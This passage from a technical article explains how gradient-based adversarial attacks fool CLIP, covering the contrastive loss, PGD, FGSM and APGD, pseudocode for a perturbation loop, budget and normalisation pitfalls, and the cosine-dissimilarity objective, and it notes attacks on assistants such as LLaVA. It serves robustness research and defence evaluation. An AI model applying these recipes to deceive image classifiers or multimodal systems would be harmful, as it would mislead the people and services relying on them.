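# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on CLIP: the loss, the norm and the perturbation budget

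## How CLIP matches images with texts, and what an attack changes

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. It scores how well an image and a piece of text match, and developers use it to label images, search image collections and feed images into chat assistants. An adversarial attack on CLIP is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that is computed to make those scores wrong. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker differentiates a score with respect to every pixel value to find out whether to raise or lower each one. The attacker must choose what to increase or decrease (the loss), how to measure the size of the change to the image (the norm) and how large a change to allow (the budget). The effects of these choices depend on how CLIP gets from an image to a label.

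### Two encoders, one space

CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images, f, and another for texts, g. Each network returns a vector, called an embedding, and image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so they can be compared directly. CLIP scales both vectors to length one and takes their dot product, which gives their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, a number from −1 to 1. The original lengths don't affect this number, and *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that one could stretch every image embedding by a different factor without changing any cosine similarity.

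Nothing in the architecture puts a photograph of a dog near the word "dog". That comes from training. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity s_ij of every image i with every text j. Of these roughly one billion numbers only N belong to true pairs. The loss is

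L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(λ s_ii) / Σ_j exp(λ s_ij) ) + log( exp(λ s_ii) / Σ_j exp(λ s_ji) ) ]

The first logarithm grades the choice of a text for image i, the second the choice of an image for text i. The factor λ is the logit scale, which CLIP learns along with its weights and which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Training of this kind is called contrastive because a true pair needs a higher cosine similarity than its competitors in the batch, and not a high one in absolute terms. (This is why the similarities further on look so low.)

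### From similarity to label

Zero-shot classification is the same matching task with a list of texts that the user writes. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP: Connecting text and images*, gives the case of sorting photos of dogs from photos of cats: one checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" is the likelier partner of each image. The fixed part of the sentence, "a photo of a {label}", is the prompt template. With K class texts t_1 to t_K, the score of class k is

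s_k(x) = f(x) · g(t_k) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t_k)‖ )

and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Users who want probabilities put the scores through a softmax:

p_k(x) = exp(λ s_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(λ s_j(x))

Some papers instead give 1/λ, which is 0.01 for CLIP, and call it the temperature. The scale λ doesn't change which class gets the highest probability, only how high that probability is.

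Take a photograph of a dog and three class texts, with cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20.

| Class text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" (correct) | 0.30 | 30 | 0.993 |
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.25 | 25 | 0.007 |
| "a photo of a car" | 0.20 | 20 | 0.00005 |

The image's similarity to the "dog" text is 0.05 higher than its similarity to the "cat" text, and this difference decides the label. Multiplying by 100 raises the difference to 5, so the softmax makes "dog" e^5, or about 148, times as probable as "cat". Without the scale, the three similarities would give nearly equal probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The angle between the image and text embeddings is about 72.5 degrees for "dog" and 75.5 degrees for "cat".

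These numbers are invented but ordinary. The usage example in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository compares one picture with "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and prints probabilities of 0.9928, 0.0042 and 0.0030. Inverting the softmax shows that the top text leads the next by 0.055 in cosine similarity. A second example in the repository, with a hundred classes, ranks "snake" first at 65.31% and "turtle" second at 12.29%, a lead of only 0.017 in cosine similarity.

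The absolute values are realistic too. *LAION-400M* (2021), a data set of captioned web images, left out every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a cut-off chosen by inspecting examples. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) reports an average of 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044, over 22,200 mismatched pairs of images and texts. Matching pairs in the same material averaged only about 0.24, but all the pictures showed construction sites, so the wrong texts fitted them better than wrong texts usually do. Unrelated pairs score well above zero because image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the shared space, an effect called the modality gap. A similarity of 0.30 is therefore a good match, and the scores of right and wrong texts lie within one or two tenths of each other.

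Suppose a change to the photograph lowers its similarity to the dog text from 0.30 to 0.24 and leaves the other two similarities unchanged. The label becomes "cat", with a probability of 0.73. The angle between the image embedding and the embedding of the correct text has grown by less than four degrees.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be an image with d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct class. In the definition that Schlarmann and colleagues use, written here with a perturbation δ, the image x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

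‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

argmax_k s_k(x + δ) ≠ y

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation, measured in a chosen norm, to the budget ε. If the norm is l_inf and the budget is 4/255, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than four of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The second condition keeps the result a valid image, since a fully white pixel cannot get whiter. The third requires that any wrong class has the highest score, by any margin. An image that CLIP already mislabels meets all three conditions with δ = 0, so attacks are of interest only for images that CLIP initially classifies correctly. CLIP's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after the attack.

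This definition does not include a loss. The third condition is either met or not, and almost no tiny change to the pixels changes the label, so the condition's gradient is zero nearly everywhere and cannot guide an attack. The attacker must instead use a smooth loss that tends to produce a wrong label as it is increased or decreased. Several losses are possible, and some work better than others.

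The label depends on the image's embedding, which the budget limits only indirectly, by limiting changes to the pixels. How far the embedding can move within a given pixel budget depends on the encoder, and in ordinary CLIP it can move very far. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* that projected gradient descent, the standard iterative attack, reduces accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1 to 1.1 percent.

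### Who the attacker is, and why the image

Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. This assumption is realistic for CLIP because OpenAI published the weights. The attacker also knows the class texts but changes only the image, so g(t_1) to g(t_K) stay constant and only f(x) changes in the score formula. For the attacker, CLIP is then an ordinary image classifier with K outputs. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that standard attacks on image classifiers apply to it unchanged.

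Gradient-based attacks work on CLIP because every step from the pixels to the loss is differentiable. The pixels determine the image embedding f(x), which determines the cosine similarities and then the loss, so one backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Training uses the same computation to adjust the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values to adjust, and small changes that all move the loss in the same direction add up.

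Attackers cannot follow a gradient in text as directly as they can in an image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) treats an image as a vector of real numbers and a sentence as a sequence of characters from a finite alphabet. Characters cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the vectors that represent words inside the text encoder, but a step along it nearly always produces a vector that matches no word. Text attacks therefore work by trial and error. The attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built for training blanks out a number of random positions in the sentence, picks the position where the loss rises most, and then tries random characters there. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses substitution, but of whole words,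 after masking them one at a time to find which matter most.

The size of a text change is also hard to measure meaningfully. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. "Cat" and "car" are only one edit apart, but a classifier is right to treat them differently. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study of word-level attacks in which 56.5% of the altered sentences no longer meant the same thing. A small l_inf perturbation seldom changes what a photograph shows. The text encoder is still vulnerable. With one character changed per text, CLIP classified 44.5% of the news items in the AG-News data set correctly, and the same group's fine-tuning raised this to 63.3%. But in zero-shot classification, the user usually writes the texts, while the images come from outside.

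### Where the subject came from

*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, a blog post by Fort from January 2021, gave the first demonstration about a week after CLIP's release. Fort tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, where it reached 87.37% accuracy with no further training. Fort then picked a wrong class for an image and adjusted the image by following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss towards that class. Fewer than 100 steps typically raised the probability of the wrong class above 90%, with a step size that Fort says was picked at random.

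More surprisingly, an attack aimed at one label sometimes also worked for other wordings of it. When Fort swapped in a list of near-synonyms, CLIP matched an airplane altered to read as "frog" with "toad". On a list of long descriptions, it matched an airplane altered to read as "deer" with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though such roundabout wordings worked much less often. An attacker who guesses the class texts only approximately may therefore still succeed. Fort took this as support for the idea that the altered image resembles the broad concept to CLIP and does not exploit a quirk of one label. In a second post, *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put the printed word "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, which was enough to make CLIP answer "bird", and then changed the answer to "frog" by perturbing the pixels.

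Fort showed that such images exist and are easy to find, but set no perturbation budget and reported no robust accuracy, so the posts don't measure how fragile CLIP is. Mao and colleagues (2022) made the question a research problem in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. The usual defense, adversarial training, is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers on the attacked images. This assumes a fixed list of classes, whereas CLIP's users can supply any list. Mao and colleagues therefore asked whether robustness learned on one data set would carry over to classes not included in the fine-tuning, which they called zero-shot adversarial robustness. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), aligns the embeddings of attacked images with those of the correct class texts. Its robust accuracy was on average more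 than 31 points higher than the original CLIP's over ImageNet and 15 other data sets.

TeCoA has since become the baseline that newer methods try to beat, partly because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it cuts accuracy on unaltered photographs of cars from 52.0 to 20.9 percent. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute such drops to the fine-tuning itself, which uses only the class texts of ImageNet and can distort the embedding space everywhere else.

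### Beyond classification

A search engine built on CLIP ranks images by their cosine similarity to a query, so a perturbation that turns an image's embedding away from that of its correct description also lowers the image's rank. This kind of search doesn't require a list of classes. For this reason, *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022), which tested attacks on CLIP and related models after Fort's posts and before TeCoA, had to drop cross-entropy in its retrieval experiments and attack the embeddings directly.

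Many assistants that accept pictures also contain a CLIP encoder. The openly available LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass the output of OpenAI's original image encoder, with its weights frozen, to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with a budget of 2/255, and its captioning score on the COCO data set dropped from 115.5 to 4.0. When they replaced only the CLIP encoder with a version they had made robust, the score was 57.1 under attack and 102.4 on unaltered images, so much of LLaVA's weakness came from the encoder. These assistants don't scale the embedding to length one, so its length can affect what they write, whereas zero-shot classification ignores it.

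*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes attaching a pre-trained encoder to a language model as still the dominant way to build such assistants, with CLIP and its relative SigLIP as frequent choices for images. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling are exceptions that feed patches of pixels almost directly into the language model. Harwath and colleagues find that the early layers of these models also come to behave much like an image encoder, but an attacker would have to compute gradients through the language model's layers to reach them.

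## How projected gradient descent builds the adversarial image

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a perturbation that changes the label. The attacker picks a loss L to raise, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises it, pulls back any value that has moved further from the original than the budget allows, and repeats with a new gradient. (The method is called "descent" because mathematicians usually write optimisation problems as minimisation, and raising L is the same as lowering −L.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference attack on image classifiers, and researchers have applied it to CLIP almost unchanged.

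### One attack from start to finish

To attack the dog photograph within an l_inf budget ε, the attacker first runs the text encoder on the K class texts, scales the embeddings to length one and stores them. The text encoder runs only once, and no gradient has to pass through it. The attacker then starts from either the clean photograph or the photograph plus random noise of at most ε per pixel value.

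In each step, a forward pass through the image encoder gives the loss for the current image, and a backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel value. Where the derivative is positive, the attacker raises the pixel value by the step size α, and where it is negative, lowers it by α. Two limits follow. Projection onto the ε-ball returns any value that is now more than ε from its original, and clipping returns any value below 0 or above 1. In one line:

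x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps, and Π applies both limits. Under l_inf the limits apply to each pixel value separately, so Π moves each value to the nearest number between max(0, x − ε) and min(1, x + ε), where x is the original value. The l_2 and l_1 norms need a different step and projection. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same update with the cosine dissimilarity between the image and its correct text as L, but any differentiable loss can be used.

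```
T = unit-length embeddings of the K class texts    # computed once
low  = max(x - eps, 0)
high = min(x + eps, 1)
z = x                        # or x + uniform noise in [-eps, eps]
z = clamp(z, low, high)
repeat N times:
    v = f((z - mean) / std)  # CLIP's channel normalisation, then the encoder
    s = T · v / length(v)    # K cosine similarities
    G = gradient of L(s, y) with respect to z
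    z = clamp(z + alpha * sign(G), low, high)
return z
```

The attacker checks CLIP's label only after the last step of this loop. CLIP may mislabel an image from the middle of the run but not the last one, so it makes sense to keep the first image that succeeds.

### One pixel value

Suppose one pixel value starts at 0.500, the budget is 1/255 (about 0.00392) and the step size is a quarter of that (about 0.00098). The derivative is positive for five steps and then turns negative.

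| Step | Sign of derivative | Value after the step | Value after the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.50098 | 0.50098 |
| 2 | + | 0.50196 | 0.50196 |
| 3 | + | 0.50294 | 0.50294 |
| 4 | + | 0.50392 | 0.50392 |
| 5 | + | 0.50490 | 0.50392 |
| 6 | − | 0.50294 | 0.50294 |

The value reaches its bound after four steps, and projection undoes the fifth. It can still move away from the bound, as it does on the sixth step. A value that starts at 0.998 has less room to increase because its upper limit is 1, not 1.00192.

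The table also gives a minimum number of steps. From a clean start, N steps of size α can use the whole budget only if Nα is at least ε. A random start may put a value at the wrong end of its range, and the value then has to move up to 2ε, which takes eight steps in this example.

### Why the step uses only the sign

For a very small perturbation δ, the loss is close to L(x) + Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the derivative for pixel value i. If no δ_i may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every δ_i equals ε times the sign of g_i, and the loss then rises by ε Σ |g_i|. A pixel with a tiny derivative should move as far as one with a large derivative, because the l_inf norm limits each pixel's change separately.

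Suppose the loss is the negative cosine similarity to the "dog" text and its derivatives have an average size of 0.0001. Moving one pixel value by 1/255 then lowers the similarity by about 0.0000004. Moving all 150,528 pixel values by the same amount lowers it by 0.059, which is more than the lead of 0.05 that "dog" had over "cat" in the earlier example.

The sign step keeps only the sign of each derivative and discards its size. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant changes none of these signs, so the attack takes the same steps. This covers multiplying a cosine loss by 100, as well as summing the loss over a batch of images instead of averaging it.

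Rescaling the loss in a way that preserves order also leaves the perturbation unchanged, given the same start and step size. Schlarmann and colleagues note that the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Maximising this distance from the correct text, maximising the angle and minimising the cosine similarity therefore all produce the same perturbation. The logit scale inside a softmax can change the perturbation, because it changes how much each class contributes to the gradient.

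A larger constant in front of the loss does help when derivatives are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose derivative is rounded to zero doesn't move. This happens more readily in half precision, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory but cannot represent positive numbers below about 0.00000006. A larger constant can lift small derivatives above that threshold. In their attacks on image-reading assistants, Schlarmann and colleagues ran a first round at half precision, then repeated the attack at single precision only on images for which the assistant still scored well. They describe the attack at higher precision as stronger but say it needs more computation. The combined attack did more damage than an earlier one that used single precision throughout, and took 40 minutes on average instead of more than five hours.

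### One large step or many small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest use of this idea. It computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel value by the full ε:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM as a one-step scheme for the maximisation problem that PGD tackles in many steps. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass, and would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the whole perturbation budget.

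An encoder with many layers is not linear, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel changes as that pixel and the others change. Suppose the loss rises as the pixel at 0.500 increases to 0.502, then falls as it increases further. FGSM moves the pixel to 0.50392, past the best value. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches 0.50294 on the third step, returns to 0.50196 and then alternates between these values because its steps are too long to settle at 0.502. A smaller fixed step would end nearer to the best value but would need more iterations to cross the budget.

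### Does the starting point matter?

Mądry and colleagues tested this on small networks that classified MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. For a handful of images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ε-ball and nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two perturbations, so they were separate peaks.

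An image therefore has many adversarial versions of roughly equal strength, and for these networks one random start was about as good as another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, but noted that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

Attacks on CLIP vary in their starting point. *AGFT* (Cui, Guan et al., 2026) draws the starting noise uniformly from −ε to ε, while *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) allows either a random or a clean start. Random noise is optional when the loss compares the image with a text, but necessary when the loss measures only how far the embedding has moved from its original position, because the gradient of that loss is zero at the clean image and the first step would leave the image unchanged.

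### APGD: letting the attack choose its step size

Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss level off after a few iterations, and they took this as a sign that PGD had found the highest loss available. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that when PGD used a fixed step size, the loss levelled off too low whatever the step size was, and running PGD for longer did not help. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

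Their alternative is APGD (Auto-PGD), which begins with long steps to explore the ε-ball and shortens them to refine what it has found. The first step size η is 2ε, the full width of the range that a pixel value may occupy. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD proposal z and then mixes it with the previous move:

z = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + 0.75 (z − x_t) + 0.25 (x_t − x_{t−1}) )

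Each update moves the image three quarters of the way to the proposal and adds a quarter of the previous change. This added term, called momentum, steadies the early iterations, when the steps are so long that pixels would otherwise jump from one bound to the other.

APGD decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve η. With 100 iterations they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the exploring phase is long and the later phases get shorter. APGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

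- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of the 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

After each halving of the step size, APGD resumes from the image with the highest loss so far, which may not be the latest one. Short steps explore only a small neighbourhood, so they should start from the best image found. The user sets only the number of iterations. With more iterations, APGD explores for longer, and the loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

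Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist l_inf attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models, but the average difference was small. APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the most successful fixed setting, a step of ε/4 with momentum. With two other losses, the gap was between one and two percentage points.

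So a well-chosen fixed step comes close to APGD on average. The trouble is that the right step size differs from model to model, and nobody knows it before trying. On the models where APGD lost, the best fixed step was mostly the extreme one of 2ε, which Croce and Hein attribute to defences that make gradients uninformative. All of these models were ordinary classifiers, but the step rule depends only on the loss and the gradient and carries over to CLIP as it stands. (Schlarmann and colleagues did make one change for their attacks on assistants, where they started from a step of ε instead of 2ε.)

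### Pixel values or normalised values

CLIP's image encoder receives normalised values rather than pixel values between 0 and 1. The preprocessing code in OpenAI's repository subtracts a mean from each colour channel (0.4815 for red, 0.4578 for green and 0.4082 for blue), then divides by a standard deviation (0.2686, 0.2613 and 0.2758). The usual image-loading code does this before the attack begins, so it's easy to write an attack that treats the normalised values as pixel values.

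Changing a normalised red value by ε changes the pixel's red value by only 0.2686ε. Applying the budget after normalisation therefore divides it by 3.72 for red, 3.83 for green and 3.63 for blue. An attack labelled 4/255 has an actual budget of about 1.07/255 for red. If the stated budget is 1/255, no pixel value changes by more than 0.28 of an 8-bit step, so rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image of the same size would erase the perturbation.

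This mistake can greatly inflate the reported robust accuracy. Cui and colleagues tested a CLIP encoder fine-tuned with TeCoA on 15 data sets and found an average robust accuracy of 38.5% at a budget of 1/255 and 6.8% at 4/255. An evaluator who made the mistake at 4/255 would report a figure near 38.5% instead of 6.8%.

If a step size and budget meant for raw pixels are applied to the normalised image, both are the wrong size, but the mistake is easy to miss because the attack still lowers the accuracy. Normalisation divides by positive standard deviations, so the gradient keeps the same signs and the attack still pushes every pixel in a sensible direction.

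Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 causes the opposite problem. Normalised red values run from about −1.79 to 1.93, so clipping would raise every red pixel value below 0.48 to 0.48 and lower every value above 0.75 to 0.75. These changes can be many times larger than any usual budget.

The remedy is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the encoder, as in the pseudocode above, and to keep the image's pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who works with normalised values instead must divide ε and α by each channel's standard deviation and normalise the limits 0 and 1 for each channel.

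### Before or after resizing

CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the usual CLIP encoder expects 224 by 224. The attacker can perturb the small image, then enlarge it and backpropagate through the resizing, or enlarge the image first and perturb the result. Enlarging first gives the attacker 150,528 values to change instead of 3,072, or 49 times as many.

Perturbing the small image and perturbing the large image search different sets of images, even if both attacks are labeled, say, l_inf at 1/255. Each pixel of the small image becomes a patch of about 7 by 7 pixels in the large one, and those 49 pixels can change independently only if the attacker perturbs the large image directly.

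If the enlargement copies or averages neighbouring pixels, then any perturbation of the small image becomes a perturbation of the large one that stays within the same ε. The reverse is not true. The best attack on the large image is thus at least as strong as the best attack on the small one, and usually has far more freedom. (Bicubic enlargement, which CLIP's own preprocessing uses, blurs this comparison slightly, since it can overshoot and push a few values past ε.)

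Both choices are valid, but they describe different attackers. An attacker who uploads a 32-by-32 file controls only its 3,072 values, while one who can give the encoder a 224-by-224 image controls all 150,528. Schlarmann and colleagues ran most of their classification tests at 224 by 224, but tested CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original resolutions. Their robust accuracies on these three data sets are therefore not directly comparable with those from a paper that enlarges the images before the attack, even at the same ε.

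Preprocessing shrinks and crops large photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, and most evaluations perturb the resulting image. An attacker who has to supply the full-size photograph must also pass the gradient back through the shrinking step.

### Usual settings

Recent work on CLIP mostly uses two or ten steps to create adversarial images for training, and 20 or 100 to test the finished model. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) train with both two and ten steps. Liu and colleagues don't train a defence. They first attack a model derived from CLIP for tasks such as object detection, then attack CLIP itself.

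| Paper | Attack in training | Attack in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 10 steps of 1/255; budget 2/255 or 4/255 | APGD, 100 steps for each of two losses; budget 2/255 or 4/255 |
| Cui and colleagues | 2 steps of size ε; budget 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255 | 20 steps of 1/255; budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 steps; budget 1/255 | 100 steps; budget 1/255 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 steps at budget 1/255, or 10 at 2/255; step size 1/255 | 100 steps of 1/255; same budget as in training |
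| Liu and colleagues | none | 10 steps of 2/255 per stage; budget 8/255 in total |

Training uses few steps because each one requires a forward and a backward pass through the image encoder, and the attack is repeated for every image in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Two steps of size ε are just enough to move a pixel value from one bound to the other, so even a two-step attack can reach any corner of the ε-ball.

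Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten steps because they fine-tuned for only two epochs and expected stronger attacks to make up for the short training. The original TeCoA encoder was trained with two steps for ten epochs, so both approaches use 20 attack steps per training image. When they retrained TeCoA with their settings at a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, but the average over the other data sets stayed at 38.2%. The number of epochs also changed, so we can't attribute the ImageNet gain to the longer attack alone.

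A short attack is often enough against undefended CLIP. Liu and colleagues also ran plain PGD on CLIP with ten steps at 8/255, and the share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 46.2% to 0.1%.

The step size matters as much as the step count. At a budget of 1/255, a step of 1/255 is as large as the whole budget. If the attack starts from the clean image, almost every pixel value can then only be at its original value or at one of its two bounds. A random start allows some values in between, but the attack still can't make fine adjustments, and taking a hundred steps instead of twenty doesn't change that. APGD, by contrast, can reduce its step size to ε/64 or less within a hundred steps.

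## The cosine objective: moving the image embedding away from the correct text

PGD needs a loss to raise. For CLIP, researchers often choose the negative cosine similarity between the perturbed image and its correct text, so that each step turns the image embedding further away from the text that describes the image. The attacker solves

minimise cos( f(x + δ), g(t_y) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

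which is the same as maximising L = −s_y(x + δ). This is the cosine-divergence objective. Papers also call it cosine dissimilarity, a cross-modal attack or minimising the CLIP score, and some write the loss as 1 − s_y. The added constant has no effect on the gradient. In the PGD pseudocode above, L(s, y) simply becomes −s[y].

### Cosine, angle and distance

Let u be the image embedding scaled to length one, and t the embedding of the correct text, also of length one. Multiplying out the squared distance between them gives the identity that makes the cosine and distance attacks equivalent:

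‖u − t‖² = u·u − 2 u·t + t·t = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The fall in cosine similarity from 0.30 to 0.24 that turned the dog into a cat raises the squared distance from 1.40 to 1.52.

The identity requires both vectors to have length one. If the image embedding z keeps its raw length r, the squared distance becomes r² + 1 − 2r cos θ, and an attack can increase it just by making z longer. CLIP's prediction does not depend on this length, so lengthening z would not change the label.

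### The gradient

The cosine similarity is z·t / ‖z‖, where z = f(x + δ) is the raw image embedding. Changing z changes both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator contributes t/‖z‖ to the derivative, the denominator contributes −(z·t) z/‖z‖³, and together they give

∇_z s_y = (t − s_y u) / ‖z‖

The attack moves z in the direction opposite to t − s_y u, which is the text embedding with its component along u removed. This vector is perpendicular to u because their dot product is s_y − s_y = 0. A small step therefore rotates z and leaves its length almost unchanged.

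In a two-dimensional example, the text embedding is (1, 0) and the raw image embedding is (3, 9.54), which has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the text. The gradient of the similarity with respect to the image embedding is (0.091, −0.0286), which is perpendicular to that embedding. To lower the similarity, the attack moves the embedding in the opposite direction, which decreases the first coordinate, increases the second and turns the embedding away from the text.

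The squared length of t − s_y u is 1 − 2s_y² + s_y² = 1 − s_y² = sin² θ, so by the same formula the gradient has size sin θ / ‖z‖.

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Squared distance | Gradient size times ‖z‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 72.5° | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 75.5° | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.00 | 90° | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.30 | 107.5° | 2.60 | 0.95 |
| −1.00 | 180° | 4.00 | 0.00 |

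A matching image and text in CLIP have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 to 0.30. The gradient there is already 95 to 97% of its maximum size, so the attack has a usable gradient from its first step. The gradient grows slightly as the similarity falls to zero, then drops back to 95% at −0.30. The large starting gradient is a side effect of the modality gap. If matching pairs had similarities close to 1, the gradient would start close to zero, as it does when the attacker compares the image only with its own clean embedding.

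PGD needs the derivative for each pixel value, which the chain rule supplies:

∂s_y/∂x_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · (t − s_y u) / ‖z‖

The first factor is the direction in which the embedding moves when pixel value i changes. The derivative is large if that direction aligns with t − s_y u, the direction that raises the similarity fastest. ‖z‖ is positive and the same for every pixel, so dividing by it does not change the signs that an l_inf attack uses.

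The encoder determines which pixel patterns turn the embedding most easily. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the energy of adversarial gradients on ImageNet by spatial frequency, with broad shapes at the low end and fine texture at the high end. In four CLIP image encoders, about 89 to 95% of the energy lay in the middle and high frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and they left visible wavy artefacts. An unrestricted attack therefore gains little from changing the large shapes in the picture, because faint texture is much more effective.

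### Why the objective is common

The objective undoes part of what CLIP learned in contrastive training. For image i, that training pushes u in a direction proportional to

t_i − Σ_j p_ij t_j

where p_ij is the softmax probability of text j. The first term pulls the image towards its own text, and the sum pushes it away from whichever texts currently compete for it. The cosine objective reverses the pull and drops the sum. An attack that reversed both would also draw the image towards the competing texts, as cross-entropy does.

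Leaving out the competing texts is practical because the attacker then needs only one text. Someone who alters a photograph of a dog before uploading it to a service must know that the picture shows a dog, but not whether the service's other labels are "cat" and "car" or the thousand classes of ImageNet. It barely reduces computation, since the text encoder runs only once in either case.

The loss also doesn't depend on the logit scale, because it has no softmax. Groups that use different scales, or don't report them, still run the same attack.

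The text can also be a caption instead of a class name in a template. Captions work equally well, and they suit photographs that come with a description but no label. *QT-AFT*, a set of CLIP encoders fine-tuned for robustness, was trained on perturbations guided by captions. A caption has no natural list of wrong alternatives, so a loss that needs them usually has to use the other captions in the batch.

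In image search, this objective matches the attacker's goal exactly. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the query, and two others have 0.28 and 0.27. Attacking the first photograph changes only its own score, and lowering that score to 0.25 drops it from first place to third. The objective also suits attacks on a filter with a fixed cut-off, such as the threshold of 0.3 used to build LAION-400M, because pushing the similarity below the threshold removes the image-text pair. In classification, by contrast, all the scores come from the same image embedding, so moving it changes them all.

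### Three studies that use it

In SAFT, the fine-tuning method of Zhang and colleagues, the formula for the attack loss extends the objective from one text to M descriptions of the correct class:

L = −(1/M) Σ_m cos( f(x + δ), g(t_y^(m)) )

Averaging in this way adds almost no computation, because the average of the dot products u·t_1 to u·t_M is the dot product of u with the average text embedding. The attacker can compute that average embedding once and use it in place of t, and the gradient keeps the form derived above. Zhang and colleagues settled on five descriptions per class because more did not reliably help.

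Nie and colleagues use the plain version with one text. They call it a cross-modal attack and built it to test their defence, CSR (Contrastive Spectral Rectification), which corrects suspicious images before CLIP classifies them. With 50 steps and an l_inf budget of 4/255, the attack reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 0.0%, so a loss that contains no wrong class can still make the model mislabel practically every image.

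Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, used the objective to compare two designs of encoder. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention maps to set how much each patch draws on the others. Differential attention computes two maps and subtracts one from the other:

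A = A_1 − λ A_2

Here λ is a learned weight, initialized at 0.8, and is unrelated to CLIP's logit scale. The subtraction largely cancels what the two maps have in common, which is meant to remove irrelevant context. One might expect it to cancel adversarial noise too.

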